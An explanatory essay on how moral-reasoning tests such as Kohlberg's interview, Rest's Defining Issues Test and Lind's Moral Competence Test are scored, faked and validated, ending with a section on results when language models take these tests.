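Rest and his colleagues introduced the N2 score in 1997 to use some of this information. It begins with what is almost exactly the P score. To this it adds a measure of how far the respondent separates sophisticated considerations from simple ones in her ratings. The scorer takes her average rating of the postconventional questions, subtracts her average rating of the personal interest questions, and divides the result by the standard deviation of her ratings of both kinds. If 5 means very important, and she gives the postconventional questions an average of 4.0 and the personal interest questions an average of 2.5, with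 a standard deviation of 1.2, the result is

(4.0 − 2.5) / 1.2 = 1.25

Someone with the same standard deviation who rated the personal interest questions 3.7 on average would get only 0.25. The scorer multiplies this figure by three to give the two parts similar influence, then adds the parts together. Finally, the scorer rescales the total so that N2 scores have the same average and spread as P scores.

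The idea came partly from Lind, who noticed in the 1970s that university students separate high-stage from low-stage statements more sharply than school pupils do, and partly from a study of dental students who had taken an ethics course. After the course, the students gave more weight to postconventional considerations and were also more willing to reject simplistic ones. The P score cannot directly measure this second change.

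In the data that Rest's group reanalysed, N2 separated levels of education more clearly than P did and showed larger gains after ethics courses. On other criteria, such as the comprehension test, the two scores did about equally well. They correlated at about .95, so most people rank about the same on both.

Rest's group adopted the P score in the 1970s because it produced the patterns they expected more consistently than the alternatives did, including higher scores for more educated people. They later tested dozens of possible replacements against the same kinds of patterns before settling on N2. The studies they used to compare N2 with P included the study of dental students that had suggested N2 in the first place. This is a reasonable way to build a sensitive instrument, but if researchers choose a score partly because it rises with education, that rise is not strong evidence that education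 improves moral reasoning.

The order of the stages has better support. *Stages of moral judgment development* applied a statistical model to 55,319 completed tests and found that the order of the stages in people's answers matched the theory well. This order could reflect how hard the considerations are to appreciate, as Rest thought, or how much educated people respect them.

### Typical scores

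The table gives average scores from the study of 200 American students in which Rest and his colleagues introduced the second version. They indicate what ordinary scores look like, but they are not national norms.

| Level of education | P score, first version | N2 score, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Ninth grade (age 14 to 15) | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| New university students | 28.7 | 30.6 |
| Final-year university students | 33.7 | 40.4 |
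| Graduate and professional students | 53.9 | 53.3 |

Scores differ greatly between levels but also vary widely within each one, with standard deviations of roughly 10 to 14 points, so many final-year students scored lower than many new ones. The top group doesn't represent graduate students in general, because 37 of its 53 members were studying dentistry, 13 were at a seminary and three were working towards doctorates in moral philosophy. In another study, which followed 263 students through university, the average P score rose from 35.8 to 45.8, both well above the figures in the table.

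### Answer sheets with Christmas trees

Anyone can answer a multiple-choice test without thinking, and some respondents have filled in the bubbles to draw a Christmas tree. Rest's group therefore discards the answers of people who leave too much blank, rate nearly every question the same, or repeatedly rank a question highly after rating it as unimportant.

Some test-takers may choose whatever sounds most profound. To catch them, the DIT includes a few questions that sound impressive but are meaningless. In the famine dilemma, the meaningless question is plainly "Is the epitome of eating reconcilable with the culpability of stealing?" Rankings give points to meaningless questions in the same way as to postconventional ones, and the second version of the test excludes anyone who gives the meaningless questions more than 10 points in total.

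The results depend considerably on where the researchers set these limits. The original checks would have excluded 46 of the 200 students, including 58% of the ninth-graders, while the newer checks excluded only eight. So the ninth-graders' average P score of 23.0 comes from about 20 of the 47 who took the test.

The meaningless questions can identify someone who responds only to long words, but not someone who understands every question and picks the sensible considerations she knows educated people admire. She may rank them quite differently from how she would weigh them in her own life.

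### Lind's test of fairness to the other side

Lind thought that a preference for high-stage arguments was not an ability. Lind (2013) distinguishes an affective and a cognitive aspect of moral behaviour, which he considers inseparable. Roughly, the affective aspect is which moral principles a person favours, and the cognitive aspect is how well she can use them when she judges. He calls the cognitive aspect *moral competence* and measures it with a questionnaire, the Moral Competence Test, which he originally called the Moral Judgment Test.

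The test has two dilemmas. In one, workers break into their company's offices to look for evidence that managers have been listening in on them. In the other, a doctor gives a dying woman in great pain a fatal dose at her request. After each dilemma, the respondent says whether the action was right, then rates six arguments for it and six against it from −4 (strongly reject) to +4 (strongly accept). Each set of six has one argument from each of Kohlberg's stages, so there are 24 ratings, four for each stage.

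The C score is the percentage of the variation in these ratings that the stage of the arguments explains. To find the total variation, the scorer subtracts the respondent's average rating from each rating, squares the differences and adds them up. To find the variation explained by stage, she replaces each rating with the respondent's average for that argument's stage and repeats the calculation. The C score is the second sum divided by the first, multiplied by 100.

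A respondent who rates every argument for her own position +4 and every argument against it −4 gets a C score of 0. Her average rating is 0, and the total variation is 24 × 4² = 384. She gives two ratings of +4 and two of −4 at each stage, so her average for every stage is also 0 and stage explains none of the variation.

Another respondent pays no attention to which side an argument supports. He rates every Stage 1 argument −4, and the arguments at the later stages −3, −1, +1, +3 and +4. His average is also 0, and the total variation is

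4 × (16 + 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 + 16) = 208

All four ratings at each stage are the same, so replacing them with the stage average changes nothing. Stage explains all 208 points, and his C score is 100.

As these two cases show, Lind uses "competence" to mean the ability to judge an argument by its moral quality, even if it opposes one's own opinion. This is much narrower than the ability to reach sound verdicts. The respondent who scores 0 may be right about both dilemmas and have excellent reasons, yet be unable to see any merit in the other side's arguments.

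It is also narrower than the ability to recognise good arguments. If the second respondent reversed all his ratings, accepting every appeal to punishment and rejecting every appeal to universal principles, stage would still explain all of the variation and he would still score 100. Lind expects preferences and competence to develop together, so he would presumably think such a person very unlikely. The C score alone cannot rule out this pattern, but researchers can check for it in the ratings themselves.

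A more practical problem is that the C score depends on how strongly respondents feel about the dilemmas. Suppose someone's ratings rise with the stage of the arguments, from −2 through −1, 0, 0 and +1 to +2, and she adds 2 points when an argument supports her opinion and subtracts 2 when it opposes it. Stage contributes 40 to the total variation and her opinion contributes 96, so her C score is 100 × 40 / 136, or about 29. If she had cared less about the dilemmas and adjusted her ratings by only 1 point, her opinion would have contributed 24, and her score would have been 100 × 40 / 64, or about 63. Her ability to tell the arguments apart is the same in both cases. A high C score may therefore mean that a person judges opposing arguments fairly, or that she doesn't care much about the dilemmas.

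Rest's group applied Lind's formula to DIT answers and found that it did not improve on the P score. This was a poor test of Lind's idea because the DIT's questions are fragments that mostly avoid defending either choice, so they give respondents little chance to be fair or unfair to an opposing argument.

### Writing the reasons down

John Gibbs, who had worked with Kohlberg on the longitudinal study, kept the production test but removed the interviewer. He and Keith Widaman published the Sociomoral Reflection Measure in 1982. Respondents write down their reasons, and a scorer matches these to descriptions of the stages. A later short form has no dilemmas. It asks how important it is to do things like keep promises, tell the truth and obey the law, and why.

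Gibbs's measure can be given to a whole class at once, so it takes much less time to administer than the interview. But nobody can ask what a vague answer means, and people who write easily have an advantage. The measure also gives no credit for ideas that people recognise but can't express, which was Rest's main objection to the interview.

| Test | What the respondent does | What is scored | What can inflate the score |
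|---|---|---|---|
| Kohlberg's interview | Explains her choices aloud and answers follow-up questions | The stage of her reasons | Verbal skill, or training in moral philosophy |
| Gibbs's measure | Writes down why certain values matter | The stage of her reasons | Ease in writing, or familiar phrases that no one questions |
| Defining Issues Test | Rates 12 considerations for each dilemma and ranks the top four | P: the weight she gives to postconventional considerations. N2: this, plus how far she rates them above personal interests | Choosing what an admired person, or a political group, would choose |
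| Lind's test | Rates 24 arguments for and against two decisions | C: how much of the variation in her ratings the stage explains | Having no strong opinion about the decisions |

### Can people fake a higher score?

People can pretend to be worse at arithmetic than they are, but not better. If the DIT measures how far people's moral understanding has developed, they shouldn't be able to fake a higher score on it either. Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone tested this in *The Relationship between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation* (1983) by having people take the test as themselves and again as someone with different politics. They found that people could raise their P scores by answering as a political radical.

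The participants hadn't learned any moral philosophy in the meantime, so they must already have been able to recognise the considerations that earn points. Emler and his colleagues concluded that adults who score lower on the DIT are not less developed, and that conventional and postconventional reasoning in adults differ mostly in political outlook.

People who take the same test twice may guess what the researchers expect and exaggerate their answers. But *Morality vs. ideology* (2002), from accounting research, reports further evidence of political bias from an experiment that compared separate groups, which makes exaggeration on a second attempt a less likely explanation.

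Hau's *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test*, however, found that Chinese junior high school students could not raise their scores when asked to answer as someone with high principles of justice would. Hau took this as support for Kohlberg's view that the test measures a cognitive capacity. Both results may be right. Young adolescents may score low because they don't understand the most advanced considerations well enough to pick them out, while adults may score low because they understand them but disagree about how much they matter. Hau's students also had a vaguer role to play, since it is easier to imagine what a radical would say than what a person of high principle would.

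Rest's group replied several times. In *What does the DIT measure?*, a response to later experiments by Emler and others, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) accept that people's scores change when researchers tell them to adopt a different attitude to the test. They deny that this shows what the test measures when people answer normally. This is a good defence of the DIT as a measure of what people honestly consider important, just as a personality test can still be useful for other people even if an actor can fake it. But it is a weak defence of the claim that a low score shows a lack of understanding, because the people who raised their scores evidently already understood.

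Some of the group's own evidence supports this reading. Narvaez and Bock cite a study of fundamentalist seminary students who could use postconventional ideas but set them aside for statements about maintaining norms, which better fitted their religious beliefs. They got lower DIT scores as a result. The definitions of the schemas also make religious and political conservatives likely to score lower. In *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach to Morality Research*, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (2000) require postconventional ideals to be open to scrutiny, and say that fundamentalist ethics fails this test because its followers don't allow their account of God's will to be questioned. They give Richard Nixon's "Silent Majority" as one example of the maintaining norms schema. A person may understand the argument that moral ideals ought to be open to scrutiny and still reject it.

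The group's main statistical reply is that politics can't account for everything the DIT predicts. Students in the 1999 sample answered a questionnaire about issues such as abortion, free speech and the rights of people accused of crimes. The N2 score still correlated .51 with support for civil liberties after controlling for religious fundamentalism and for how liberal or conservative the students said they were. This shows that the DIT doesn't just measure whether people are liberal, but it doesn't rule out a political explanation, because the students described their politics with a single answer on a five-point scale, and the outcome was itself a set of political opinions. The questionnaire's designer had chosen its controversial statements because they best separated supporters of civil liberties from people who supported rights more selectively.

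Lind thinks that his own test avoids the problem. He claims that people can imitate someone else's moral preferences but can't fake a higher C score, because they would need the ability that it measures. His claim has some merit. A respondent who pretends to be a radical may rate radical conclusions higher, and the more her ratings depend on which conclusion an argument supports, the lower her C score will be. To raise it deliberately, she would have to notice that very different arguments belong to the same stage and rate them alike.

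But sorting the arguments correctly raises her score whether or not a good argument from the other side would change her mind. Someone who had studied Kohlberg's stages could identify each argument's stage, give the four arguments at each stage the same rating, and score 100 without considering either dilemma. Lind's claim is therefore most plausible for respondents who don't know how the test works.

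## What do the scores of these tests predict?

If Kohlberg's interview and the DIT measure moral competence, people with higher scores should behave better on average, and their advantage should come from something moral, not just from a large vocabulary or a Western education. High scorers do behave a little better on average. But the link is too weak to predict what any one person will do, and much of the difference in scores is associated with schooling.

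### Scores and conduct

Augusto Blasi's *Bridging Moral Cognition and Moral Action* (1980) is the classic review of the evidence on conduct. Ten of the 15 delinquency studies he selected found that delinquent adolescents reasoned at a lower stage than others. Another article, *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action*, describes the correlations he collected between moral reasoning and action as consistently small.

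Later meta-analyses, which combine many studies, had similar results. Wu and Liu (2014) found an average correlation of .20 between moral reasoning and behaviour in response to ethical dilemmas. Villegas and Vargas-Trujillo (2015) also found .20, for a much wider variety of behaviour.

A correlation of .20 means that differences in scores account for 4% of the variation in conduct (.20 × .20 = .04). If scores and conduct both follow a bell curve and we pick two people at random, the person with the higher score will also be the better behaved about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. People's moral identity, or how central being moral is to their view of themselves, predicts conduct about as well. A 2016 meta-analysis of 111 studies found that it correlated .22 with moral behaviour.

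Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, present the evidence for the DIT more favourably. They cite a review in which 32 of 47 measures of helpful behaviour or good professional decisions were significantly related to DIT scores. Chance alone would produce two or three such results, so there is almost certainly some link. But the count doesn't show how strong the link is, because significance depends heavily on the size of the study. If the true correlation is .20, a study of 50 people has roughly a 28% chance of producing a significant result, and a study of 200 people has about an 81% chance.

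The true link between reasoning and conduct is probably stronger than .20, because random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. The DIT has a reliability of about .80, which means that about a fifth of the variation in its scores is random error. Measures of conduct are often much worse, since a researcher may observe a person only once. If their reliability is .50, an observed correlation of .20 implies an underlying correlation of

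.20 / √(.80 × .50) = .32

This helps Kohlberg's theory, but it doesn't help an employer who wants to know whom to trust, because she has only the imperfect score.

The gap is larger between young people who have broken the law and those who haven't. In 1990, Smetana and, separately, Nelson, Smith and Dodd reviewed the research and agreed with Blasi that delinquents generally reason at a lower stage than others their age. A 2006 meta-analysis of 50 studies found a difference of 0.76 standard deviations, so a random non-delinquent would outscore a random delinquent about 70% of the time. The difference was especially large for delinquents who were in institutions or had low intelligence, and in studies whose scorers knew which group a respondent belonged to. Some of it may come from confinement, ability or the scorers' expectations.

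In *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?*, a meta-analysis of 23 studies with 4,376 participants, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found a correlation of only .10 between psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a lack of remorse, and performance on moral reasoning tasks. They conclude that there is at best modest support for the idea that psychopathic people fail to understand moral principles. If they are right, many people who care little about others can still recognise or produce respectable moral reasons.

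This gap between reasoning and conduct has persisted. Goenaga, Lopera and Villada (2021) reviewed 80 studies of moral judgement published between 2005 and 2020 and listed the divergence between judgement and behaviour among the main themes.

Kohlberg's own theory gives one reason to expect a weak link between scores and behaviour. People at any stage can defend either choice in a dilemma, so a stage predicts conduct only when its reasons mostly favour one action. A high scorer may also know what she ought to do but be too frightened or selfish to do it, so her score can measure her reasoning accurately and still predict her behaviour poorly.

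### Reasoning about one's own life

Dennis Krebs and Kathy Denton argued in 2005 that Kohlberg's dilemmas elicit people's best moral reasoning. They found that people reason at lower stages about conflicts in their own lives than about the Heinz dilemma. For example, someone who talks about the rule of law when judging Heinz's theft may think mainly about her job when deciding whether to report her own mistake. In an earlier experiment, Denton and Krebs interviewed people both at a university and while they were drinking at a bar or party. Participants reasoned at a lower stage in the social setting, and those who had drunk more tended to score lower.

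These findings fit poorly with Kohlberg's idea of "hard" stages and better with Rest's view that people use several kinds of reasoning at once. But Rest's view makes it harder to say what a score predicts, because two people with the same score on hypothetical dilemmas may differ greatly in how much they fall back on simpler reasons when their own interests are at stake.

Krebs and Denton proposed replacing Kohlberg's approach with a more pragmatic one based on how people use moral judgements in everyday social life. John Gibbs, who had developed a written alternative to Kohlberg's interview, replied in *Should Kohlberg's Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality Be Replaced* (2006). Gibbs accepts that Krebs and Denton raise legitimate questions and that many of Kohlberg's successors also find his model inadequate. But he calls their proposal premature because it takes too little account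 of improvements such as Rest's schemas. He also thinks they may have underestimated how closely stages are related to behaviour, including sudden behaviour in emergencies.

In an emergency, a rescuer has no time to construct an argument. If people at higher stages help more often in such cases, their past reasoning may have become a habit, as Hanno Sauer suggests it can. Or a third factor, such as a caring upbringing, may make people both reason well and help quickly. A correlation between stage and behaviour would be consistent with either explanation.

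Rest and colleagues accept a limit on what their test covers. They distinguish *macromorality*, which concerns a society's laws and institutions, from *micromorality*, which concerns how people treat those they meet. They consider Kohlberg's approach more useful for macromorality. A person may therefore score high on the DIT because she thinks carefully about the rights of strangers, and still forget her friends' birthdays or be rude to waiters.

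DIT scores predict people's opinions on public issues fairly well. Their correlations with political attitudes typically range from .40 to .65, which means they account for 16% to 42% of the variation. Combined with measures of cultural ideology, they account for up to two-thirds of the variation in opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech, though part of that is due to the ideology measures. These are the test's strongest predictions, but they are weak evidence that it measures competence. That would require showing that high scorers' opinions are better, and critics such as Emler already suspect that the DIT measures political outlook.

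### Schooling and verbal ability

Education is closely related to DIT scores. In large samples ranging from junior high school pupils to people with doctorates, Rest and colleagues attribute 30% to 50% of the variation in scores to level of education, though the figure would be smaller in a less varied group. A review of about a dozen studies, with 755 students in all, found that scores rose by 0.80 standard deviations between the first and final years of university. But this pattern is weak evidence that the test measures moral competence, because Rest's group chose its scoring methods partly because they produced it.

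The psychologist David Lykken asked whether the DIT might just measure verbal intelligence. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, tested this on two groups of adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability. The adolescents outscored both their average-ability peers and university freshmen four to five years older. Their verbal ability appeared to account for the advantage, while the other psychological traits the researchers measured did not. Sanders and colleagues could not confirm that the DIT measures anything distinct from verbal ability, and they advise anyone who studies moral reasoning to measure verbal ability too.

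In reply, Stephen Thoma and colleagues reviewed more than 20 studies. According to Rest and colleagues, this review showed that DIT scores still predict outcomes after controlling for verbal ability and general intelligence. These outcomes, which Rest's group uses to validate the test, include gains from ethics teaching, helpful behaviour and political choices.

How well a test score predicts an outcome after correcting for verbal ability depends on how strongly verbal ability predicts the same outcome. Suppose the DIT correlates .50 with verbal ability and .20 with some kind of good conduct. If verbal ability correlates .10 with that conduct, the correction lowers the DIT's correlation to .17. If verbal ability correlates .30 with it, the DIT's correlation falls to .06. So a result for political opinions may not hold for honesty or helpfulness.

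Sanders and Thoma may both be right. Verbal ability could explain why gifted adolescents score so highly, and the test could still measure something else that predicts opinions on civil liberties. Verbal ability is also more than a source of error, because people need it to follow arguments about rights or social cooperation. If moral competence means understanding such arguments, a clever adolescent may have more of it than an average freshman, though nothing in the results implies that she would treat people better.

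### Women, men and care

Carol Gilligan objected that Kohlberg had based his scheme mainly on interviews with males. EBSCO's *Gender and Morality* summarises her view that women often approach morality through an "ethics of care", which emphasises relationships and responsibilities, while men lean more towards justice. A woman who thinks mainly about who will be hurt or abandoned might therefore score at Stage 3, while a man who thinks mainly about rules might score at Stage 4.

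Women score about as high as men. Lawrence Walker (1984) reviewed 108 studies that used Kohlberg's measures and found very few sizeable differences between the sexes. Rest and colleagues cite work by Thoma which found that sex accounts for less than 0.5% of the variation in DIT scores, and that education is 250 times as powerful a predictor.

Gilligan's claim that men and women emphasise different things has a little more support. Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), combined the existing research and found that women used care reasoning slightly more than men (a difference of 0.28 standard deviations), while men used justice reasoning slightly more than women (0.19). In about 58% of randomly chosen pairs of a man and a woman, the woman would use care reasoning more than the man. The effects varied between studies, and the factors Jaffee and Hyde examined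 explained only about a sixth of that variation.

In a study of 50 university students, moral reasoning depended strongly on which of three dilemmas the students were discussing. Both men and women widely used care and justice reasoning, but women were more likely than men to rely mostly on care.

But even if men and women had identical scores, the scheme could still undervalue care. If both sexes appeal to care at similar rates, a test that gives it too little credit will lower their scores by similar amounts. The DIT assigns concern for people one is attached to, such as Heinz's affection for his wife, to the personal interest schema, the least advanced of its three. The group's definition lets care count as postconventional, but only as an ideal for society that everyone could share and debate.

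Ranking attachment low makes sense in public life, where we don't want judges to favour their wives. But Rest and colleagues themselves say that in personal relationships we praise loyalty and partisan care for particular people. A parent who cares for a sick child out of affection, without consulting an ideal for society, isn't showing a lack of moral competence. Gilligan's objection is therefore strongest when someone uses the score to judge how well a person handles relationships.

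### Scores in other cultures

Kohlberg claimed that people everywhere go through the same stages in the same order. John Snarey tested this in 1985 by reviewing 45 studies from 27 countries. The results broadly supported Kohlberg up to Stage 4, but postconventional reasoning was rare everywhere. It appeared in nearly all samples from cities or the middle class but in none from traditional village societies.

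Rest and colleagues point out that Kohlberg defined the whole sequence from the perspective of its highest stages. If those stages appear mainly among educated city-dwellers, he may have mistaken the ideals of one kind of society for the natural end of moral development. Snarey argued that the scoring manual left out some mature reasoning from other cultures, such as appeals to community solidarity.

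In a 2007 review of studies that used Gibbs's written measure, Gibbs, Snarey and others again found that the basic stages and the values behind them were common across cultures. But their evidence doesn't show how widespread postconventional reasoning is, because the short form of the measure stops at the equivalent of Stage 4.

Village samples may have scored lower for reasons other than a lack of moral competence. People in villages have often had less schooling, which strongly predicts scores even within the United States. They also had to explain abstract principles aloud to an interviewer, which is harder than recognising them on the DIT. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people from different cultures with similar schooling, and ask local judges which arguments they consider wise before assigning stages to the arguments.

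### What young children can tell apart

Elliot Turiel, another American psychologist, found that young children treat moral rules differently from conventions. In experiments of this kind, a researcher asks whether it would be all right to hit another child if the teacher allowed it or if there were no rule against it. Children of about four tend to say that hitting would still be wrong. But they tend to say that ignoring a convention, such as where to put one's coat, would be fine if there were no rule about it. Many later studies have found that children make this distinction early.

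In Kohlberg's scheme, people at Stage 1 judge what is right by authority and punishment, and people clearly separate what is right from what their society accepts only at the postconventional stages. The children Turiel studied seem to make a simple version of this distinction before they start school, which Kohlberg's scheme doesn't predict.

His method can detect this because it works much like a controlled pair in which only the rule varies. A four-year-old might say that hitting is bad "because you get in trouble", which a scorer would assign to Stage 1. If she also says that hitting would be wrong even if nobody forbade or punished it, getting in trouble can't be her whole reason. A scorer using Kohlberg's interview could correctly record how she talks and still misjudge what she responds to.

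Turiel's finding has limits too. His questions are about simple, familiar acts, whereas in Kohlberg's dilemmas important values conflict. People in different cultures also disagree about what counts as a convention. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues found that people in an Indian temple town regarded many rules about food and dress as binding on everyone, although most Americans would call such rules customs.

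Rest and colleagues also reject Turiel's idea that morality and convention are separate domains. They hold that adolescents and adults move from conventional to postconventional thinking. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a child can know that hitting is wrong even if a teacher allows it, and still be unable to explain when a law is unjust. So a low stage score is poor evidence that someone can't tell a moral wrong from a broken rule.

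### Using a score

Scores are most useful for comparing groups or tracking changes in the reasons people give or favour. Suppose a university wants to know whether its ethics course teaches students to consider the rights of strangers. If students who take the course gain more on the DIT than similar students who don't, the course has probably had some effect on the considerations they rank highly. Discussing moral dilemmas is one of the classroom methods that Snarey and Samuelson describe. A review of more than 50 programmes found an average gain from such discussion of 0.41 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 in comparison groups. The university would still have to check that students hadn't just learned which answers their teachers liked.

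Selecting people for their integrity in this way would be a mistake. Suppose an employer hires only the top 10% of scorers, and scores correlate .20 with good conduct. Her recruits will behave about a third of a standard deviation better than average, which could be worthwhile across a large workforce, but about 36% of them will still behave worse than the average person. She would also tend to select better-educated people, whose advantage on the test may have little to do with how they treat their colleagues.

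A school can't assume that raising its pupils' scores will improve their conduct, since the correlation between the two may come from schooling, upbringing or intelligence. The school could test this by randomly assigning some classes to discussions of moral dilemmas and others to lessons of equal length on another subject. It would then record how the pupils behave over the following months, when they don't know that they are being tested. If the discussions raised scores but didn't change conduct, the pupils would have learned to give or prefer different reasons.

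## What happens when Kohlberg-type tests are given to language models?

Since 2023, researchers have given language models the Defining Issues Test (DIT), Lind's test and dilemmas like those in Kohlberg's interview. Recent models outscore typical graduate students on the DIT, and when models write out their reasons, most of those reasons seem to belong to Kohlberg's highest stages. Such scores are weak grounds for trusting a person and even weaker for trusting a model, because the evidence for what the scores mean comes from people.

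### One respondent, many runs

Researchers usually find a model's average score by testing the same model many times, whereas psychologists test many people once each. A model can answer the same question differently each time because it normally picks each word partly at random. Researchers treat these runs much like a sample of people.

A model that starts each run afresh has no memory of its earlier answers, unlike a student who judged the Heinz dilemma 48 times. Researchers can therefore change the wording of a dilemma and see how the same model would have answered if they had given it the new version first.

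The spread of scores means something different for a language model than for a group of students. If 50 students get similar scores, students like them probably reason alike, but similar scores from 50 runs of one model mean that it gives much the same answer whenever it gets the same question. Another thousand runs would make the model's average more precise without showing how it would answer a different dilemma, or even the same dilemma reworded.

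### Answers that depend on labels

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's moral choices. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study by Takemoto that compared models' choices with people's in scenarios where a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. When they relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, chose "(B)" almost every time it gave a valid answer, and most of its apparent moral preferences reversed.

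A model that chooses by label can seem to have moral preferences if the scenarios are unbalanced, as these were. In the scenarios about numbers, choosing Case 1 spared the larger group three times as often as the smaller one. In those about species, choosing Case 1 spared pets three times as often as humans. A model that always chose Case 1 would therefore have appeared to favor larger groups over smaller ones and pets over humans.

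Oh and Demberg balanced the scenarios and gave four models 16 versions of each, with the labels swapped, the order reversed or the punctuation changed. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave the same answer to all 16 versions in only 12.6% of scenarios, and the other three did so in under 2%. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas.

Requiring sixteen identical answers is a strict standard, though. Given how often each change altered Llama 3.1's answers, only about 2% of them would have stayed the same through all the changes if each change had affected scenarios at random. The model must have been fairly consistent on some scenarios and inconsistent on others, and it was most consistent about saving more lives and saving humans over pets. People also waver over close cases, but presumably not because someone has renamed the options. A researcher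 who uses only one version of a question can't tell whether an answer reflects a preference or the question's layout.

Some newer models are much steadier. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) estimates how much such features of a question bias a model's verdicts. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimates are indistinguishable from zero when the model reasons before it answers. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, at least one kind of bias remains clear at every setting.

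### Defining Issues Test scores from GPT-3 to GPT-5

The DIT asks respondents to choose among 12 numbered considerations, so the order of the list could affect the score. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) therefore gave seven models 48 versions of each dilemma, with the considerations and possible decisions in different orders. They used five of the six dilemmas from the original DIT, leaving out one about a doctor and a fatal overdose because most of the models would not answer it. They also wrote four new dilemmas, in case the published ones were in the models' training text. In one, Timmy must choose between attending a friend's wedding and fixing a software bug that puts customers' privacy at risk.

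GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had an average P score of 29.8, close to the 30.6 that random choice would give. It often picked the considerations in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7, regardless of their content. GPT-4 scored 55.7, within the range of 53 to 63 that Tanmay and colleagues give for graduate students. Its lead over most of the other models was small. On the eight dilemmas that all seven models answered, it scored 58.8, and the five models between it and GPT-3 scored from 49.5 to 56.4.

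According to the same human figures, senior high school pupils score about 30, like GPT-3. Junior high school pupils score about 20, which is well below chance, but they aren't answering at random. They have probably read the considerations and put ones such as friendship or the law first. GPT-3 got its score largely by ignoring the content of the considerations, so even a low score means something different for a model.

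The new dilemmas give some idea of how much exposure to the test mattered. The Heinz dilemma appears in many textbooks and websites, often with sample answers for each stage, so a model has probably read such answers. Yet all seven models did poorly on two of the original dilemmas, and most did well on the new dilemma about Timmy. Remembering the published test can't explain that pattern. On the other hand, GPT-4 did worse than most other models on a new dilemma about Rajesh, a teacher who can rent a home in a vegetarian neighbourhood only if he hides that he eats meat.

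The new dilemmas have limits as a control. The human score ranges come from the published DIT, so nobody knows what a graduate student would score on the combined set of nine. A model can still be familiar with the kinds of consideration that earn points, even when the stories are new. Tanmay and colleagues also printed the dilemmas in their paper, so later models may have been trained on them too.

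Han and Chua (2026), in *Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, gave the second version of the DIT to Anthropic's Claude 4 and Claude 4.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 in the last week of August 2025. Each model took the whole test ten times.

| Average score in Han and Chua | Personal interest | Maintaining norms | P score | N2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | 20.6 | 16.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
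| Claude 4.1 | 22.4 | 20.0 | 57.6 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 18.8 | 21.8 | 59.4 | 57.9 |
| GPT-5 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 63.8 | 64.3 |

All four N2 averages are higher than the 53.3 reported for graduate and professional students in Rest's 1999 sample. In every run, the scoring classified the model as having a clear preference for postconventional considerations.

The differences between the models are harder to interpret. Claude 4 scored 5.4 points higher on P than its successor, Claude 4.1. The difference is highly significant because each model's scores varied so little, with standard deviations between 1 and 3, compared with 10 or more for students at the same level of education. But 5.4 points is equivalent to fewer than three of the test's 50 ranking points, and three swaps between neighbouring considerations could produce it. Han and Chua used the same prompts in every run, so the gap might change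 if the considerations came in another order. They suggest that frequent alignment adjustments held Claude 4.1 back, but this is a guess because they did not compare models that differed only in this respect.

They also conclude that the chatbots show developmental patterns parallel to those in people, but their study had no human group, and the newer model scored lower in one of the two model families. The six scores they report also leave out the points that models gave to the DIT's meaningless but impressive-sounding questions. That check seems especially relevant to respondents whose main skill is with language.

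Models can also respond at other Kohlberg stages when prompted to. Kim, Hong and Kim (2026), in *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*, wrote prompts to make models respond at particular stages and used the DIT to verify that the prompts had worked. Similarly, Emler found that adults could raise their P scores by answering as political radicals. A model's score without such a prompt shows only which considerations it favours by default.

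### ChatGPT on Lind's test

Lind's test should be harder to pass with eloquent answers, because it rewards respondents for rating arguments by their stage, whichever side the arguments support. Rashid, Skelly and colleagues gave it to two versions of ChatGPT, 50 times each, between May and July 2023 (*Evaluating ChatGPT's moral competence in health care-related ethical problems*, 2024). The average C score was 19.3 for ChatGPT 3.5 and 29.0 for ChatGPT 4.0. Both models tended to rate later-stage arguments more highly.

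Rashid and colleagues call both averages "medium". *Assessing moral competence in medical and psychology students* uses a finer scale, which also follows Lind, and on it the first average is "low" and the second "sufficient". Either would be a good score for a group of students. The 213 Chinese students in *Moral judgment competence of midwifery students and its influencing factors*, for example, averaged 11.8.

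But ChatGPT's scores varied widely from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 11 for each version, compared with 7.5 among the midwifery students. A single run is therefore a poor guide to how ChatGPT would score the next time. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that Lind's test was meant for comparing groups, not for testing one participant repeatedly, and that the two dilemmas may have been in the training data.

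ChatGPT 4.0 was not especially fair to both sides. In the dilemma about workers who break into their company's offices, it gave arguments against the break-in an average rating of 2.9 and arguments in favour 0.7. If we apply Lind's calculation to its average ratings for this dilemma, the side an argument supports accounts for about 63% of the variation, and the argument's stage for about 31%.

### Thirteen models write their own reasons

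The DIT and Lind's test supply the arguments, but Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, had 13 models write their own, which is closer to Kohlberg's interview. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, and had from about 8 billion to 671 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model responded to six dilemmas, about Heinz, a trolley, a lifeboat, a doctor who must decide whether to tell the truth, stolen food and a broken promise.

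The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The first only asked for a response, the second told the model to reason step by step, and the third told it to answer as a moral philosopher. They collected three responses to each combination, more than 600 in total. Another model then assigned each response a stage.

| Stage | Models' answers | Kasat and colleagues' estimate for people |
|---|---|---|
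| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
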